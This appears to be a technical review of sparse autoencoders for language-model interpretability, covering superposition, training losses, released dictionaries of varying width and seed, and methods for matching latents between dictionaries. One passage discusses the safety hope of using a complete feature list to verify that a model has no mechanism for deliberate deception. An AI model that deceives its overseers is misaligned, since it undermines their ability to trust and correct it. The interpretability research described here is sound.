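# Feature splitting and seed stability in sparse autoencoders: evidence from released dictionaries of several widths and seeds

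## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a model's features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reproduce the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, while using only a few of its own units at a time. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. They are appealing because many of their units respond to things a person can name, such as percent signs, adverbs of frequency or text in the base64 encoding. Some researchers hope these units are the model's own concepts, while others think an SAE gives one useful description of the model among many possible ones.

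### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The list at a given point in the model is the token's activation vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually record these vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, or from a layer's MLP, the block of neurons that follows the attention step.

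Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was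 absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

Sharing has a price, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate with three features in a plane. Give the features three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

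$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose only the middle feature is present, with strength 2, so that the activation vector is $2d_2 = (-1,\ 1.73)$. Its components along the three arrows are −1, 2 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, which occurs because the arrows are not perpendicular. Setting negative values to zero leaves 0, 2 and 0, the correct strengths. But if all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel to the zero vector, and no method can distinguish this from the case where no feature is present. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

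The evidence for superposition is solid in toy networks, but in large language models it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that two features stored along perpendicular directions make neurons look polysemantic when those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they had trained specifically to rule superposition out.

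### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If a model does store its features as overlapping directions, the task is to find those directions from recorded activations alone. An SAE attempts it in two steps. With $x$ for an activation vector of $n$ numbers, and $m$ for the number of units in the SAE, usually several times larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

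The top line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a detector for one unit, $b_{enc}$ shifts the detector's reading up or down, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the readings to zero. The result $f(x)$ is a list of the $m$ units' activations. The bottom line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus a constant offset $b_{dec}$. The columns of $W_{dec}$ form the dictionary.

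Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts only the SAE's own parameters, over billions of recorded activations, to make this loss small:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the copy. $S$ penalises codes with many or large activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily that penalty counts. With more units than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write any given $x$ as a sum of the dictionary's directions, and the sparsity penalty selects one with few active units. The loss does not depend on what the model does with $x$ afterwards. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the downstream effects can then serve as an independent check. It also means that the loss does not directly reward an SAE for finding directions the model uses.

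Four ways of enforcing sparsity recur in the literature:

- ReLU with L1 sets negative readings to zero and adds the sum of all activations to the loss, which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that remain.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of tokens, *k* per token on average, so that a complicated token can use more units than a simple one.
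- JumpReLU gives every unit its own learned threshold, sets readings below it to zero, and penalises the number of active units directly.

Most training recipes also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty could halve its activations and double the length of its decoder directions, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

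Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose several numbers, including the width $m$, which is the number of units in the dictionary. Nobody knows how many features the model has, so nobody can set the width to match. L0 is the average number of units active on one token, so a low L0 means high sparsity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Their narrowest SAE, with 768 units, has about 35 active on an average token, and their widest, with 98,304, has about 44.

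Explained variance measures the quality of the copy. It is one minus the ratio between the SAE's squared error and the error one would make by always guessing the average activation vector:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Even with a good score here, the model may not behave normally when the copy replaces the original. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) therefore use the rise in the language model's prediction error after the swap as their main measure in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

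The seed is the number that fixes the random initial weights and, in some studies, the order of the training data. It can matter because the loss surface has many separate low points, and where training starts can determine which one it reaches.

### Latents, features and the order of a dictionary

Early papers used "feature" both for a unit of an SAE and for a concept inside the model, which assumes that the two correspond when that is the point in question. Lieberum and colleagues call the SAE's unit a latent, and much of the later literature does the same. A latent is one row of the encoder together with the matching column of the decoder. A feature is a concept or direction that the model is supposed to use, and a latent may capture one feature, part of one, several or none.

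A latent is easy to define exactly, but a feature is not. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a real chemical regularity found by a protein-folding model but not by chemists. They tentatively settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. A researcher who asks whether a latent matches a feature is therefore comparing an exactly defined object with a rather vague one.

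Comparing latents with other latents avoids that problem but raises a more mechanical one, because the order in which an SAE stores its latents is arbitrary. The three arrows from above can form a complete SAE in which $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are both the encoder rows and the decoder columns, $\sigma$ sets negatives to zero, and the offsets are zero. The activation $2d_2$ then produces the code (0, 2, 0) and the reconstruction $2d_2$. If the same latents are stored in the order $d_3$, $d_1$, $d_2$, the code becomes (0, 0, 2), but the reconstruction is still $2d_2$. Reordering the latents leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and the loss is also identical.

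We can compare these two dictionaries slot by slot using cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. This pairs $d_1$ with $d_3$, $d_2$ with $d_1$, and $d_3$ with $d_2$. Every pair scores −0.5, so the two SAEs appear to have no features in common, even though they contain the same features in a different order.

A dictionary of 16,384 latents can be ordered in 16,384 factorial equally good ways, and the random initialization determines which order a training run produces. Any sensible definition of "the same dictionary" therefore has to ignore order. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call a reordered copy a "shuffled" SAE and conclude that one must match each latent to its counterpart in the other dictionary before measuring how similar the two are.

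### The hope for a complete list

Leask and colleagues use the term "canonical set of units" for what many people wanted from SAEs. Such a set is unique, meaning there is only one correct version; complete, meaning it leaves out no feature; and atomic, meaning no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

The wish for a complete set of features comes largely from AI safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term aims, Olah (2023) wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot support such a claim, because it measures average behaviour on inputs like those in the test set, and the worry is about rare behaviour on inputs nobody thought to try. With a complete set of features, one could go through the features and the connections between them and check that no mechanism for deliberate deception exists. Olah calls this idea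 "vague" and "highly speculative". Elhage and colleagues had made the same argument the year before, and added that a full list might also expose dangers nobody had thought to look for.

The argument depends on all three conditions. If the list is incomplete, the dangerous feature may be missing from it. If an item combines several features, an inspector may label it by a harmless one and miss a dangerous one. And if another training run would have produced a different list, finding no dangerous feature in this one is not enough on its own to show that the model has none.

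In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) argues that the weaker versions of the assumptions behind this programme are probably true and the strong versions probably false. He doubts that many individual researchers hold the strong version outright, but argues that the plan to list every feature and check each one for safety depends on it.

Paulo and Belrose take a more modest view, concluding that an SAE's latents should be treated as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", one of several possible ways to divide the space into categories. On this view there is no correct width, and Leask and colleagues accordingly advise trying several and keeping whichever suits the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist at all. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient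 post-hoc description". They took no official position, but finding similar latents in different models inclined them towards the idea that features exist beyond any single model.

The choice between the two views affects fewer conclusions than it may seem to. A merely useful dictionary can still support positive findings. If a researcher changes the activation of a latent and the model's behaviour changes with it, that result holds whatever other dictionaries exist. But such a dictionary cannot show that the model contains nothing else, which the safety argument requires.

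Interpretable latents also don't show that an SAE has found the model's features, because a dictionary can look almost as interpretable as a fully trained one when its directions have barely moved from their random starting values. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder or the encoder at its random starting values, or kept the decoder's directions close to theirs, and trained everything else as usual. On a test of how well a written description of a latent predicts when it will be active, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Harder tests do distinguish the two, including one that measures whether editing a few latents can steer the model on a specific grammatical task.

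### Three settings to vary

A more direct test is to train several SAEs on the same layer of the same model, varying the width, sparsity or seed, and see whether the dictionaries agree. If a canonical set of features exists and SAE training finds it, changing each setting should have a predictable effect on the dictionary.

Widening a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features, extra latents beyond some width would instead fill gaps or sit idle, a change in sparsity would alter how many latents a token uses but not their directions, and a change of seed would alter only the order of the latents. Yet Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the latents in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B reappeared in a second run with a different seed. The disagreement may be less chaotic than that number suggests, since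 *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds that the latents that fail to recur still lie within regions of activation space that do. Agreement between seeds also depends on sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports agreement of about 64% for TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token and close to zero with 256.

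Training two SAEs that differ only in their random seed is the clearest test of whether the dictionary is unique. Changing the width or sparsity also changes the problem the SAE has to solve, so a defender of canonical units can argue that one setting was right and the others wrong. That argument does not apply when only the seed differs. If the two runs disagree, this kind of training does not determine a unique dictionary, though the model might still have features that a better method would find. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it could mean that both runs found the model's features or that a systematic bias in the loss function distorted both in the same way.

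## Released dictionaries that vary in width, sparsity or seed

Training dictionaries for a large model takes a lot of computing power and storage, so most comparisons use dictionaries that a research group has already published. Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations for it. Comparisons of published dictionaries are limited to the settings the group chose. Two dictionaries isolate the effect of width only if they match in everything else that matters, and few released pairs do so exactly.

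### What each release varies

Some releases increase the dictionary width in steps while keeping the model and layer the same, so researchers can check which latents of a wider dictionary are new. Leask, Joseph Bloom and their co-authors released eight such dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann, Leask, Bloom and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. One latent in the wider dictionary responds to the word "with" and nearly matches a latent in the narrower one, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Another responds to "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35.

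Gemma Scope includes a "feature-splitting" suite, which Lieberum and colleagues built to study how features split as dictionaries get wider. It covers the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths doubling from 2^14 (16,384) to 2^19 (524,288) latents. The rest of the collection covers every layer of both models at three sites (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), but mostly at only two widths per model. Each combination of layer, site and width has several dictionaries with different sparsity levels, which brings the collection to more than 2,000 dictionaries.

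*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It varies width and sparsity at four depths in each model (about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through). For the residual stream, each of these layers has twelve dictionaries, one for each combination of four widths (16k, 64k, 256k and 1m) and three target L0 values (10, 50 and 150). The other two sites lack the 1m width.

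The main public source of SAEs trained with different seeds is EleutherAI's checkpoint repository, *sae_overlap*. Most of its dictionaries are TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and their widths include 768, 4k, 32k and 131k. Some folders hold a repeat of the same training run with another seed, and others hold runs with *k* changed from 32 to 128.

| Release | Model and location | What changes | What stays the same | Best suited to |
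|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 ladder | GPT-2 Small, one layer | Width, 768 to 98,304 latents | Model and layer | Splitting over a 128-fold range of widths |
| Gemma Scope, feature-splitting suite | Gemma 2 2B after layer 12; 9B after layer 20 | Width, 2^14 to 2^19 latents | Sparsity coefficients, initial seed | Splitting in larger models |
| Gemma Scope, main collection | Every layer and three sites of Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Sparsity coefficient; layer and site | Width, initial seed | Effect of sparsity at one width |
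| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, four depths | Width (16k to 1m) and target L0 (10, 50, 150); seed at one setting | Training recipe | Width and sparsity together |
| *sae_overlap* | Pythia-160M, chiefly the sixth MLP; some GPT-2 | Seed, width, *k* | Training data and their order | Seed dependence |

SAEBench, a 2024 benchmark by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, is more useful for comparing ways of enforcing sparsity. Paulo and Belrose cite it for the finding that JumpReLU and TopK latents split more often than ReLU latents.

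### Unequal training along a ladder

In Gemma Scope, dictionaries with 2^14 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with 2^15 to 2^19 latents on 8 billion. Comparing 2^14 with 2^15 therefore changes both the width and the amount of training data, while comparisons among the wider dictionaries keep the token count the same. This matters because training length affects what a dictionary contains: Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes two seeds agree more.

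The same two layers also have dictionaries with about a million latents, the next width up. Lieberum and colleagues leave these out of the suite because they trained them with a different range of sparsity coefficients. They also trained them on 16 billion tokens.

A release can also include several widths trained in a single run. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes dictionaries of 32,768 latents whose first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents also serve as smaller dictionaries. All the widths therefore share the same seed and data. But the narrow dictionaries were trained as parts of the wide one, so they are a poor guide to what a narrow SAE would learn by itself. McDougall and colleagues also trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in this nested way, so comparing widths in Gemma Scope 2 is a different experiment from comparing them in Gemma Scope.

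### Why equal coefficients do not give equal L0

The Gemma Scope dictionaries of different widths have matching sparsity coefficients, but they can still use different numbers of latents per token. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent, so a latent is worth activating only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Lieberum and colleagues rescale the activations so that their average squared length is 1. At $\lambda = 0.0006$, an active latent therefore has to reduce the squared error by more than 0.06% of the average squared length.

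Suppose an activation contains three perpendicular components, each of length 0.03 and therefore of squared length 0.0009. A narrow dictionary has one latent for component *a*, one for component *b* and none for *c*. Activating both latents costs 0.0012 and removes 0.0018 of error, so both are active and L0 is 2. There are two ways in which a wider dictionary could change this:

- It gains a latent for *c*. Activating it costs 0.0006 and removes 0.0009, so L0 rises to 3.
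- It gains a latent that points along the sum of *a* and *b*. This one latent removes the same 0.0018 as the separate two did, at half the cost, and L0 falls to 1.

A real dictionary gains both kinds of latent as it widens, so the coefficient is not enough to predict the net change in L0. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of existing features, as in the second case.

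L0 drifts more across widths in some ladders than in others. For Gemma 2 9B, the dictionaries trained at $\lambda = 0.0006$ all have an L0 near 50. In the GPT-2 ladder, L0 rises by roughly a quarter from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. A researcher who needs equal L0 can pick the released dictionary closest to the target at each width, but these will usually have different coefficients. Paulo and Belrose found that raising *k* in TopK SAEs lowers the agreement between seeds even at a fixed width, so the choice of dictionaries can affect the conclusion.

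TopK avoids the problem by fixing the number of active latents directly. McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2 but replaced the sparsity term with one that has a target, $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

Here $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. With a target of 50, tokens with 40 and 60 active latents both incur a penalty of $4\lambda$, so training pulls L0 towards the target from either side. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B model's dictionaries gives L0 ranges of 10 to 20 for "small", 30 to 60 for "medium" and 60 to 150 for "large". Two "medium" dictionaries of different widths could therefore still differ in L0 by a factor of two. The exact value is in each dictionary's configuration file.

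The two Gemma collections also differ in how they treat latents that are active on a very large share of tokens. Gemma Scope retains a cluster of them, while McDougall and colleagues penalized them and report that an aggressive version of the penalty removes every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. If such a latent appears in only one collection, the penalty rather than the model may explain its absence from the other.

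### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues do not state a seed in the Gemma Scope paper, but DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose in personal communication that it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same one. Gemma Scope therefore contains no pair of dictionaries that differ only in their seed, so researchers cannot use it to measure seed dependence.

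The shared seed also affects comparisons between layers. At the start of training, Lieberum and colleagues drew random decoder directions, scaled them to length one and copied them into the encoder. Two dictionaries with the same shape and seed should get the same random numbers, so latent 500 at layer 10 would start out pointing in exactly the same direction as latent 500 at layer 11. The residual streams at neighbouring layers are also similar, because each layer only adds its output to the stream. Latents that start out the same and train on similar data may well end up close together, even if a different start would have led the two layers to different dictionaries.

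This casts doubt on a 2024 result by Nikita Balagansky and colleagues, who used these dictionaries to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Good matches suggest that a feature persists from one layer to the next. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results are "likely dependent" on the shared seed. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not retrain any of the dictionaries to test it. A direct test would be to retrain one layer's dictionary with a new seed and repeat the matching.

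The effect of the shared start can also be checked without further training. If it is responsible for many of the matches, matched latents should often have the same index in both dictionaries, whereas a random one-to-one matching of 16,384 latents would pair only one of them, on average, with its own index. A high share of equal indices would not make the matches spurious, since both latents might have reached a real feature near their common start. It would show that the agreement is weak evidence of how well independently trained dictionaries would match.

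There is some evidence that decoder directions can stay close to their starting values during training. McDougall and colleagues built SAEs that span several layers by starting from their finished single-layer dictionaries, and the decoder directions remained fairly close to where they started. Random directions presumably move much further, since these starting directions were already good. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations) from the dictionaries for the corresponding base models, so a resemblance between the two sets is partly due to their shared starting point.

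The effect of the shared seed is harder to judge when comparing widths. A dictionary with 32,768 latents needs twice as many random directions as one with 16,384. Depending on how the software generates them, the first half of the larger set may repeat the smaller set exactly or be unrelated to it. Neither Lieberum and colleagues nor Paulo and Belrose say which applies to Gemma Scope. If the sets overlap, some latents in dictionaries of neighbouring widths started from the same random directions, and those dictionaries will look more alike than independent runs would. If they don't, the shared seed should make little difference.

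Any such bias would inflate agreement between widths, so a latent that recurs at all six widths is weaker evidence for a feature of the model than it appears. If a latent has no counterpart at the next width, it is missing despite any advantage from a shared starting point.

### Different seeds, identical data

The EleutherAI dictionaries have the opposite design. Paulo and Belrose varied the random initial weights but trained every SAE on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, in the same order. Any difference between two of their runs therefore comes from the initial weights, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware.

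Training on the same text in the same order also makes the seeds easier to match than fully independent runs would be. Each training step adjusts the latents to fit one batch of activations. If both runs receive a batch with many legal citations at step 1,000, latents that already respond a little to citations are adjusted in the same way at the same point in training. If one run receives it at step 1,000 and the other at step 500,000, the first dictionary is still forming while the second is largely settled. The order of the data can therefore influence which latent ends up covering which pattern, and a shared order removes that source of disagreement. Sharing the text has a similar effect, because both runs train on the same rare words and miss the same ones. The overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured is therefore probably somewhat higher than two groups working independently would get.

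In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues describe their training as robust to the seed, based on two seeds at layers 2, 6 and 10. The seed determined both the initial weights and the data samples. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between seeds with identical data, and attribute the difference to the smaller dictionaries and ReLU activation in the earlier work. Data order is evidently not the main reason for the difference, since the study that varied both the weights and the data found more agreement. The size of its separate effect is unclear, but could be measured with four runs that combine each of two seeds with each of two data orders.

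Gemma Scope controlled its training data less strictly. Several training jobs drew batches from a shared server, and because some ran faster than others, they did not necessarily receive the same data in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues accepted this for efficiency. Two neighbouring dictionaries in the series therefore share a seed but may have been trained on slightly different data.

The number of seeds determines what one can learn about an individual latent. With two, a latent either has a counterpart in the other dictionary or does not. In its first write-up of the project, EleutherAI trained two seeds at each width, and for the paper Paulo and Belrose extended one setting, with 32,768 latents, to nine. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with identical data. They use them to estimate a latent's reappearance probability,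 the share of other runs in which it finds a counterpart. If the true probability is $p$ and there are $N$ other runs, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a latent that reappears half the time, the standard error of the estimated reappearance rate is about 0.18 with eight other runs and 0.05 with 95. Nine seeds are enough to separate latents that almost always reappear from those that almost never do, but too few to rank the ones in between.

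Gemma Scope 2 could eventually extend such measurements to larger models. According to a note to its table of released models, it includes extra random seeds at the four chosen depths, but for only one combination of width and L0. These are enough to measure seed dependence at that setting in Gemma 3, but not how it changes with width or sparsity.

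## How latents are matched between two dictionaries

Comparing two dictionaries takes the same four steps whether they differ in seed, width or sparsity. A researcher scales every decoder vector to length one, computes the cosine similarity between every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other, pairs the latents, and sets the minimum similarity for a pair to count as a match. The first two steps are nearly the same in every paper, but the pairing method and the cutoff vary, and these choices can make the same two dictionaries look half identical or almost entirely different.

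### The cosine matrix

Only the direction of a decoder vector matters, since its length can be traded off against the latent's activations. Once all vectors have length one, their cosine similarity is simply their dot product. If $a_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in dictionary A and $b_j$ that of latent $j$ in dictionary B, the comparison starts from the matrix

$$c_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$$

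Row $i$ of the matrix lists how close latent $i$ of A is to each latent of B. For two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the matrix has about 268 million entries and takes roughly a gigabyte of memory. For two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each, it has 17 billion entries and takes about 69 gigabytes.

Some researchers use the absolute value of each cosine, so that −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* because they treat two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering, rescaling and flipping signs turns one into the other. They borrow the idea from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, where a signal's coefficient can be negative. This equivalence fits less well when an SAE's activations cannot be negative, because a latent that can only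 add a direction cannot replace one that can only subtract it. Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored some features as pairs of opposite directions, and matching by absolute cosine would count the two features in such a pair as the same.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Suppose each dictionary has three latents, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
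| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **A2** | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **A3** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. This pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, at cosines of 0.95 and 0.90, and A3 with B3, at 0.30. The usual cutoff is 0.7, which Gerasimov and colleagues took from Leask and colleagues. At that cutoff, two of A's three latents have a counterpart in B. The mean of the three best cosines is 0.72.

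One-to-one matching allows each latent of B only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total. Of the six possible pairings, the best is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, which totals 1.65. Swapping the partners of A1 and A2 lowers the total to 1.30. A2 is therefore matched with B2 at 0.40, only one of the three latents counts as shared, and the mean falls to 0.55.

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching measure different things, so both results are correct. If A has two latents for a concept that B covers with one, nearest-neighbour matching matches both to B's single latent, while one-to-one matching leaves one of them without a close match.

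The nearest-neighbour result also depends on the direction of the search. From B to A, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30, so only one of three latents has a counterpart and the mean is 0.55. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) average the two directions. A one-to-one matching between dictionaries of equal width is the same in both directions. If the widths differ, the extra latents in the wider dictionary have no partner, so nearest neighbours are more natural for comparisons across widths, such as stitching.

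The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one-to-one pairing of latents without trying every pairing, which would be impossible for real dictionaries. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling the width takes about eight times as long. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

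The algorithm maximizes total similarity, which sometimes means breaking up a close pair. If the rows of a two-by-two similarity matrix are (0.95, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.10), keeping the 0.95 pair gives a total of 1.05, while choosing the two 0.75 pairs gives 1.50. The algorithm therefore chooses the 0.75 pairs, and a latent with a 0.95 counterpart is recorded at 0.75.

The two kinds of matching agree more often than these examples suggest, at least for dictionaries of equal width. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs the vast majority of latents with their nearest neighbour, and that using nearest neighbours instead barely changes the shared fraction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that each method counts as matched, and found that the intersection of the two sets was 97.8% of the size of their union. They use nearest neighbours because the method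 needs much less computation and judges each latent separately.

### Four published measures

The simplest measure is the mean maximum cosine, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues used in their study of end-to-end training. It averages the best match of each of the $m$ latents:

$$\text{MMC}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j c_{ij}$$

In the three-latent example it is 0.72 from A to B and 0.55 from B to A.

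The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which Song and colleagues propose as a standard score, uses the best one-to-one pairing instead:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|c_{i\pi(i)}\right|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings, and $\pi(i)$ is the partner of latent $i$. The example scores 0.55. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs.

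Paulo and Belrose decide for each latent whether it is shared. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, on the decoder vectors and on the encoder rows, which gives two pairings. Latent $i$ is shared only if both pairings give it the same partner $j$ and both cosines exceed 0.7:

$$\pi_{dec}(i) = \pi_{enc}(i) = j, \qquad c^{dec}_{ij} > 0.7, \qquad c^{enc}_{ij} > 0.7$$

They check the encoder because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out identical but can diverge during training. A sanity check in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows that comparing only the decoders can give misleading matches. Li copied trained SAEs, keeping every decoder vector in place but moving the encoder rows to other latents. Each copied latent still had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original, but removing the copy had nearly the same effect as removing the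 original in none of 640 cases.

Reappearance probability extends the comparison to many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take one dictionary as the anchor and count how many of the $N$ others contain a close enough latent:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j c^{(k)}_{ij} \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if dictionary $k$ has a match for latent $i$ and 0 otherwise. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most 4.

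*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines "stable" differently. It uses the same cosine cutoff, but its main experiments compare against only two other seeds and count a latent as stable if it has a match in both. A latent that reappears in 70% of runs would pass this test about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) but would fall far short of 95%. The two stable fractions are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model, layer and width.

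### Shares and mean cosines

It is tempting to compare a finding that 50% of latents are shared with a finding that the mean cosine is 0.5. The numbers measure different things. A share counts the pairs above a cutoff and ignores how far above or below it they are, while a mean includes every pair, however poor. Three invented sets of matched pairs show how far the two can diverge:

| Cosines of the matched pairs | Mean cosine | Share above 0.7 |
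|---|---|---|
| Half at 1.00, half at 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |
| All at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| All at 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |

Jedryszek and Crook trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds and computed several measures for the same dictionaries. With one common recipe, the mean maximum cosine was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a cosine above 0.7. Only 1.7% passed a test like Paulo and Belrose's, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. The drop could come from several latents sharing one nearest neighbour or from encoders that disagree, and the reported results don't separate the two causes.

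They then added a penalty on large weights. The mean maximum cosine fell to 0.39 and the nearest-neighbour share to 43%, but the strict share rose to 12.5%. The dictionaries therefore became less alike by the first two measures and more alike by the third. Excluding latents that stopped working during training raises the strict share from 12.5% to 22.5%.

### What chance alone produces

A mean maximum cosine of zero is practically impossible, because the best of thousands of random matches is always somewhat positive. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's activation vectors, the standard deviation is 0.036. For the best of $F$ independent draws, a standard approximation gives

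$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this approximation gives about 0.16, slightly above the true average of about 0.14. A dictionary eight times as wide raises the approximation only to about 0.18, because it depends on the logarithm of $F$.

This baseline is higher than the average absolute cosine of a random pair, which Jedryszek and Crook give as $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or about 0.03 in 768 dimensions. The random-pair average is the right reference for questions such as how perpendicular the latents within one dictionary are, but it is too low for best matches.

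The chance baseline for the share of latents matched above a cosine similarity of 0.7 is effectively zero. A random pair in 768 dimensions reaches 0.7 with probability below one in $10^{80}$, so even 268 million pairs should produce no false match.

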